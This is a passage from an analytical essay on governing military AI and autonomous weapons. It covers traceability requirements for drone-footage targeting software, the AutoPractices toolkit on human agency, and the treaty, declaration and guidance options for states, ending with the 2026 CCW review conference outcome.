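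One can also try the method on traceability. The British ministry has no separate traceability principle. *The UK's AI Principles* lists human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The American traceability principle, quoted in *Taming the Killer Robot*, calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

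Suppose an army wants software that marks vehicles in drone footage as probable rocket launchers, for an analyst to check. In the first step, the board identifies the risks at each stage and the people accountable for them. In the second, it decides that the purpose of traceability is to let somebody find out why a strike went wrong and who could have prevented it. It might then write requirements like these:

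| Stage | Accountable | Possible failure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Army | The supplier won't reveal where its training images came from | The contract gives the army access to data and design records |
| Design | Army and supplier | Nobody remembers why the software flags a vehicle at 70% confidence | A named person records each such choice and the reason |
| Development | Army and supplier | Most images come from one desert, and later users don't know | The supplier lists its sources and their known gaps |
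| Evaluation | Army and supplier | Testers approve one version and the army receives another | Every test result carries a version number |
| Operation | Army | Investigators cannot reconstruct what the analyst saw | The system logs the footage, the alert and the analyst's decision |
| Retirement | Army | Staff delete the logs before an inquiry | The army archives them for a fixed period |

In the third step, the board weighs conflicting aims. Detailed logs help investigators, but an enemy who captured them would learn what the army had been watching. The board might accept partial logs if analysts use the tool only for training on old footage, but insist on complete, encrypted logs if the tool contributes to strikes.

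Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Suppose one version of the software wrongly flags 2 in every 100 ordinary trucks but can't show why, and another wrongly flags 5 but highlights the features that led to each alert. The board can't choose between them on the principles of reliability and transparency alone. If analysts could use the highlighting to catch four of the five errors, but could catch none of the unexplained ones, the second version would be safer in use. The board could ask for an experiment to find out whether they can. The method makes a particular group responsible for finding an answer and writing down its reasons, though it doesn't produce the answer itself.

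### From principles to working practices

Blanchard also took part in AutoPractices, a project that started from the experience of practitioners. It began in June 2024 under Ingvild Bode at the University of Southern Denmark, with European Research Council funding. The project studied human agency, which the team defined as a person's capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used.

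The definition covers designers, buyers and commanders as well as the person operating a weapon. Blanchard had written in 2024 that ethics might need a new concept to replace meaningful human control. A year later he wrote a preprint with Bode and her colleague Anna Nadibaidze on moving the debate "from human control to human agency".

Nadibaidze and Bode prepared the AutoPractices Project's *Map of Practices* (2025) with input from the rest of the team. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the team asked invited experts eight open questions in an online survey and interviewed some of them. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and discussed a draft at two workshops. By July 2025, 47 people from every continent except Antarctica were involved, all in a personal capacity. They included lawyers, engineers, campaigners, and serving and former military personnel.

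The answers fell under eight themes: keeping decisions with humans, letting them intervene, feedback between users and developers, training, political and policy judgement, testing, accountability, and risk assessment. One participant wanted contracts that oblige suppliers to modify a system at no extra cost if changes in its performance reduce human control. Another wanted to slow the process down so that people have time to assess what the system produces, except in urgent cases such as incoming missiles. The map also includes advice against acquiring a system that designers and testers have not made understandable and predictable.

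This is evidence of what a varied group of experts recommends. The team did not observe armed forces at work or measure whether the practices improve decisions. It began with nine themes it expected from the literature, and most of them reappear in the final eight, although the team says the initial themes did not determine the analysis.

The final product was the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit based on contributions from 49 people. Blanchard presented it on a panel at the REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026, SIPRI reported. It contains 54 practices, some of them repeated at several stages of a system's life. Its main requests differ by audience:

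- Policymakers should decide what a system is for, where nobody may use it and how much risk is acceptable before development begins. Higher risks should require more human intervention. Governments buying a system should commission independent tests and not rely only on the vendor's claims or an ally's results.
- Developers should document gaps in the training data. They should design interfaces that offer several courses of action without nudging the user towards one, and that display the data points behind a proposed target.
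- Users should practise checking the system's output against other information, keep to the planned circumstances as far as possible, and log the targeting process. The team suggests recording data during use, as an aircraft's black box does.

Eleven of the practices come before development. This makes sense, since an operator can't pause a system that wasn't designed to be paused. But many of the practices require people to make a choice without any guidance on how to make it. For example, policymakers should set "risk thresholds", and designers should balance giving users enough information against overloading them. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo had criticised the Defense Innovation Unit's guidance for much the same reason. The AutoPractices Project leaves organisations to develop their own approaches, so an army could say it follows the toolkit while accepting very high risks.

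### Criticism and adoption

Critics of AI ethics principles doubt that better guidance will be enough. Luke Munn, whom Blanchard and colleagues quote, called such principles "meaningless", "isolated" and "toothless". He was writing about AI in general, but "toothless" applies easily to armed forces' principles, because armed forces write their own and can usually decide what happens when someone breaks them. Charles Raab has argued that an organisation that marks its own homework cannot validly claim to be trustworthy. Secrecy makes this problem worse in defence, because outsiders often cannot check the organisation's assessment of itself. *Taming the Killer Robot* notes that the Pentagon's private contractors had not matched its commitments.

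Blanchard and his co-authors accept much of this, which is why they want independent boards and external audits. Their own independence is also open to question, since Dstl funded both 2024 papers and Taddeo sat on the British ministry's ethics advisory board. In both papers they disclose the funding and state that the work does not represent the ministry's views. They disclose Taddeo's seat in the paper on the three-step method.

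No defence body appears to have said publicly that it has adopted the three-step method or the AutoPractices toolkit. Several have their own frameworks, including the British directive on dependable AI (JSP 936) and toolkits from NATO and the United States. The AutoPractices toolkit has reached diplomats, though. Bode (2026) cited it at informal UN exchanges in June, when she recommended channels for passing concerns up and down the chain of command.

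It is hard to tell how far armed forces follow even their own principles. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) found it "difficult to establish" how states that are speeding up their purchases of military AI apply their commitments. The pressure for speed is strong, and in January 2026 the US Secretary of War directed his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Goussac and Boulanin worry that governments in a hurry will cut the procurement steps through which they could enforce their principles. They recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, testing protocols and the documents suppliers must hand over.

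## Treaty, declaration or guidance: the choices Blanchard says states face

A government can tighten its own rules for buying AI, but international rules on AWS need other governments to agree. Blanchard thinks governments have framed the question of international rules badly. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a 2026 opinion article for the AI publication Transformer, he criticises a "ban or bust" debate in which the only choice seems to be whether to negotiate a legally binding treaty.

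Blanchard argues that, in private, officials also consider how restrictive an agreement should be and whether it should cover human rights and security as well as harm to civilians. Some would accept a political commitment, or guidance on existing law, as a first step. He wants governments to be more open about their positions so they can find out how far they agree. They might agree on more than they thought, or they might discover so many further differences that a deal becomes harder.

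Many treaty supporters want something narrower than the word "ban" suggests. The treaty Guterres called for in 2024, for example, would follow the two-tier approach and prohibit only some AWS. Blanchard's complaint is a stronger objection to the idea that states must choose between a treaty and nothing.

### What officials told Blanchard and Goussac

Blanchard's evidence comes from interviews with officials that he and Goussac carried out for their September 2025 SIPRI report. They also spoke to people from non-governmental organisations and sorted what they heard into eight factors: the scope of any obligation, its likely effect, timing, coherence with other rules and talks, whether to accept small steps, political pressures at home and abroad, the legitimacy of the process, and who would take part.

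Officials disagreed about most of these. On timing, some feared that a treaty written too early would miss the uses of AWS that turn out to matter. Others recalled that Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 had spurred states towards the 2008 treaty banning them, and thought the GGE would act only after a similar disaster. Some expected a treaty on AWS to take another decade.

They also disagreed about whether a minimal agreement was worth having. Some thought it would be something to build on, while others feared that reluctant governments would use it to claim they had done their part. One interviewee would not accept a prohibition on "non-existent" weapons, which is roughly what a ban based on the old French definition would have been.

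Many thought an agreement would achieve little without the countries most likely to build and use AWS, such as China, India, Russia and the United States. Some replied that these countries had a poor record on IHL and shouldn't have an outsized influence on it. Security fears also make it harder to persuade states to accept limits. Ukraine and five of Russia's other neighbours cited security when they announced they were pulling back from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Positions also vary within governments, since foreign ministries tend to stress humanitarian concerns while defence ministries tend to stress military usefulness.

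This makes it believable that officials think about more than a yes-or-no question. But nobody outside the project can check confidential interviews, and Blanchard and Goussac do not say how many people they interviewed. They mostly report that "some" or "many" held a view. Officials may also sound more flexible in private than their governments will be in negotiations.

The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the report. The Netherlands co-founded REAIM and supplied the GGE's chair, whose rolling text Blanchard and Goussac recommend building on. Readers should know about these ties, though they don't show that the funding shaped the report's conclusions, and Blanchard and Goussac do criticise REAIM.

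### Four possible outputs

Blanchard and Goussac group what states could produce into three classes: a treaty, agreements short of a treaty, and governance frameworks. The middle class contains two quite different things, so there are four main options:

- A legally binding instrument could be a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty. Officials expected it to have the greatest effect, but thought it unlikely soon because of geopolitical tension and the CCW's consensus rule. A few favoured starting with like-minded states, as supporters of the nuclear ban treaty did. Others thought those states had drafted that treaty in haste.
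- A political declaration would be easier to agree and could prepare the way for law. Governments often keep such texts vague to attract more support, however, and may then treat them as the end of the matter.
- Interpretive guidance would explain how existing law applies to AWS. Experts have written manuals of this kind on naval and cyber warfare, and the United Kingdom proposed a document on AWS in 2022. States could also compile examples of how they carry out legal reviews. Some interviewees worried that only rich countries' practice would count.
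- A standing body could follow the technology and testing methods, collect reports from governments and advise the UN. States might accept one fairly easily because it would set no hard rules. It could also keep discussions going during a deadlock.

States can combine these options. Blanchard and Goussac first recommend that each government work out a position on all of them and be as open about it as possible. They also recommend that anyone who wants an instrument, of any kind and in any forum, build on the rolling text, because it already contains the views of a large and varied group of states. Finally, they recommend taking account of the risks that AWS share with other uses of AI in decisions to use force.

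They base this advice on three findings. First, focusing on whether to adopt a treaty obscures the finer considerations officials described. Second, states already share common ground, including broad support for the CCW as a forum, and progress has stalled for lack of political will and leadership. Third, states may be missing a chance to align the AWS talks with those on military AI.

The finding is weakest on "political will" because it doesn't separate hesitant governments from determined opponents. A government that opposes limits because it expects AWS to help it win a war has a different goal, not a lack of will. Better leadership might persuade a hesitant government, but it would do much less to move a determined opponent.

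### Moving the talks or widening them

In a February 2025 SIPRI essay, Blanchard, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac examined a different complaint, that the CCW was the wrong place to talk. Critics thought its agenda and membership were too narrow and disliked its consensus rule. The researchers accepted there were compelling reasons to look elsewhere, but identified four trade-offs.

The first choice is between covering more issues and staying focused. If diplomats add human rights or escalation to the agenda, they must either spend more time or discuss everything in less depth. The second is between widening the debate to other forums and avoiding duplication. A second forum provides a fallback if Geneva fails, but it costs money and staff, might produce incompatible rules, and would face the same rivalries between states.

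The third trade-off concerns political buy-in. Some governments take part in the GGE because its scope is limited and they can block a result, so they might not take part in a more open forum. The GGE is also one of the few places where the major powers still discuss arms control. Including more participants can make talks slower and shallower because their knowledge varies. Bringing in companies also risks regulatory capture, the subject of SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026).

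In the February essay, the researchers warned that if the GGE took up AI-DSS, it might have to reopen its working description of AWS and go "back to square one". This seems to conflict with the September report, in which Blanchard and Goussac complained that states were so anxious to avoid duplication that they were failing to connect the AWS talks with those on military AI.

The two positions are mostly compatible, because states can align two sets of talks without merging them. Within the existing agendas, a government could tell the GGE what it means by human judgement over an AWS, and tell a REAIM meeting what the same phrase requires of an analyst checking targets that software has proposed.

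But Blanchard and Goussac also want states to keep the shared risks in mind when they draft future mandates, including in the CCW. A mandate that included AI-DSS would create the problem they warned about in February, and they don't say how far a mandate should extend. They acknowledge that treaty supporters are unlikely to accept a merger soon, since it would imply that the CCW was failing.

### What the summits have achieved

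REAIM and the US Political Declaration are the obvious places to discuss the wider subject. Blanchard and Goussac credit both with raising policymakers' awareness of military AI, but say it was too early to assess their effects. They think the outcomes, including the Seoul Blueprint, are mostly too general to change how states behave. They make an exception for the work linked to the US Declaration, which focuses on building capacity among like-minded states.

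They also note the criticism that both initiatives leave some states out. Some officials said their governments had stayed away from initiatives outside the UN because they did not want those initiatives to replace the UN.

The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, went worse than this assessment might have suggested. Only 35 of 85 states endorsed the outcome, compared with 63 in Seoul. The United States and China did not endorse it.

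This is a problem for anyone who hopes that modest agreements will gradually lead to stronger ones. The outcome was not legally binding, so fear of a new treaty obligation can't fully explain the low number. The change in American policy since 2023 probably explains some of it, but one government's absence can't explain a fall of 28. Blanchard and Goussac want texts specific enough to affect behaviour, but a more specific text would normally be harder to endorse.

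### Is a treaty urgent, or out of date?

Campaigners think the range of options is a distraction because most governments already want a binding treaty. Edwards reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for binding rules "before it is too late". He wants to prohibit AWS that target people, and those whose workings and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. If armed forces come to depend on these weapons, governments will find it much harder to give them up.

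Blanchard could reply that the 130 states that support a treaty may want quite different ones. One might want only to restate existing law, while another might want to bar AWS from ever targeting people. He might add that a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the states most likely to use AWS.

The second reply is less convincing than the first. Several of his interviewees said that disarmament has usually begun with a minority of states or campaigners who pressed the rest to act. And a government that wants to delay can easily say that it is considering many alternatives. Blanchard's best protection against such delay is his demand that a government that prefers guidance to a treaty say so openly, and preferably offer a draft.

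Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist and former Pentagon official, has argued that the treaty talks are losing touch with what happens on the battlefield. Blanchard's article helps explain why this is a serious objection. A country at war will not readily give up autonomous drones, which can keep going when they lose their signal, fill gaps left by a shortage of soldiers, and be cheap enough to lose.

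Blanchard would probably agree about the battlefield, since he cites the war in Ukraine as a reason to hurry. He might suggest using the faster options alongside the treaty talks. For example, armed forces could compare how they test and review AWS, and a standing technical group could tell diplomats what armies are using. But a government under attack can ignore guidance even more easily than it can leave a treaty.

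### What states decided in 2026

The GGE began its last session under the old mandate in late August. Le Poidevin reported on 4 September that agreement was uncertain (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). But the group adopted a report, and 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal AWS, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

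States had argued about definitions for years, and this supports Blanchard and Goussac's view that they had common ground, though how much is less clear. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) was "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the whole report as heavily watered down.

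Support for negotiating from the rolling text had also grown, from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Blanchard and Goussac recommended this course in their report, though many of these states had chosen it before the report came out.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Guterres urged delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

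Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, followed the wording as it changed:

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with the main terms in dispute and "consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate" |
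| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

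The parties accepted the last version by consensus. Farge reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) that they have until 2028 to work on it and left open whether the result will be legally binding. Julien Thoeni, the conference's Swiss chair, said diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said more bluntly that "diplomats are very slow", according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

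In his article, Blanchard expected that at the end of 2026 states would continue identifying elements of an instrument, start negotiating a treaty, or abandon the effort. Their decision was closest to the first option. The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, since the parties are now supposed to work on an instrument itself, not just its elements. His interviewees were right that a treaty was unlikely in the short term.

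Blanchard wrote that states would "vote", but the CCW decides by consensus, and that rule determined the result. In a vote, the majority could have opened negotiations on a protocol.

The week in Geneva gives mixed support to his main thesis. Delegates looked for a middle way, and the "framework protocol" and the part-binding instrument are the sort of options he says the public debate conceals. But a government with a veto can force the choice on others, even if it may be a false one for most of them. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even after the others had stopped insisting on a treaty, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

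Supporters of a treaty could now turn to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. A resolution on AWS there, apparently from the same autumn, was backed by 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is one fewer than the 164 votes of December 2025. Two-thirds of the Assembly's 193 members is 129, so the 130 countries that the campaign counts as treaty supporters would be enough to start negotiations even if every other state voted against.

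States may not be ready to act outside the GGE. Before 2026, the reason officials most often gave Blanchard and Goussac for not doing so was that they didn't want to prejudge the GGE. They can give the same reason until 2028 because there is a new deadline in Geneva.
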